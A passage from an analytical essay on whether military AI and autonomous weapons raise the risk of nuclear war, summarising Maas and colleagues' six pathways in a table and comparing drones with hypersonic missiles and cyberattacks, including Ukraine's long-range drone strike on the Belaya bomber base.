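Maas and colleagues describe six hypothetical ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. The last column of the table separates the dangers of autonomous weapons from those of military AI in general.

| Use of AI | How it could lead to nuclear war | Does it involve autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated launch decisions | A false alarm or a software fault causes a launch | No |
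| Faster conflict | Leaders rush, or misjudge what the other side's AI can do | Partly |
| Supporting systems, such as power grids and intelligence computers | A fault spreads to nuclear command | Rarely |
| Disinformation | Leaders act on a false picture of events | No |
| Hacking | An attacker disrupts nuclear command, or leaders mistake another attack for this | No |
| Wider military use | Drones track submarines or wait near nuclear forces, so that a first strike looks possible or imminent | Yes |

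Only wider military use clearly involves autonomous weapons. Maas and colleagues' conclusion that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war is therefore much broader than Aguirre's, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave most of these dangers in place. They also worry that countries racing for an advantage will deploy AI before it is safe, which could happen with a warning system as easily as with a drone.

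### Do other weapons create the same dangers?

Bogosian asked campaigners to compare autonomous weapons with hypersonic missiles and AI-assisted cyberattacks, which raise similar worries. Each of the three dangers has a precedent in an older weapon, but not always the same one.

Governments could attack without risking their own people long before they had drones. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at targets in Afghanistan and Sudan without endangering pilots. In 2019 it called off air strikes on Iran and reportedly launched a cyberattack instead. Missiles and hacking can punish an enemy, but they cannot hold a town or patrol a border for months. If machines could do that, leaders could fight long wars with few deaths on their own side, which no existing weapon allows. Current drones are far from replacing an army, so this difference concerns the future more than the present.

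Cyberattacks already happen at machine speed, and they can be even more confusing than a clash between drones because the victim may not know what the intruder wanted. Maas and colleagues note that an attack on computers used for both conventional and nuclear forces could look like an attempt to disable the nuclear forces. They add that very fast missiles give the defender less time to decide and leave it unsure whether a warhead is nuclear. Missiles are more dangerous than drones in this respect, because leaders may have to respond before the missiles land.

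Missiles are also a greater threat than drones to most nuclear forces. A precise missile can destroy a silo or a submarine in port within minutes, and Russian planners already feared such an attack from the United States. Drones work better against soft targets that someone can approach unnoticed, and perhaps against mobile missiles that an attacker must search a wide area to find.

The largest difference is who can attack. Belaya, one of the bases Ukraine hit, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from the Ukrainian border. Attacking nuclear bombers at that distance would once have required long-range missiles or saboteurs willing to go in person. Ukraine did it with cheap drones and hired truck drivers who did not know what they were carrying. Satellites could also have detected where an intercontinental missile was launched, but they cannot tell that a truck at a fuel station is carrying drones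 until its roof opens.
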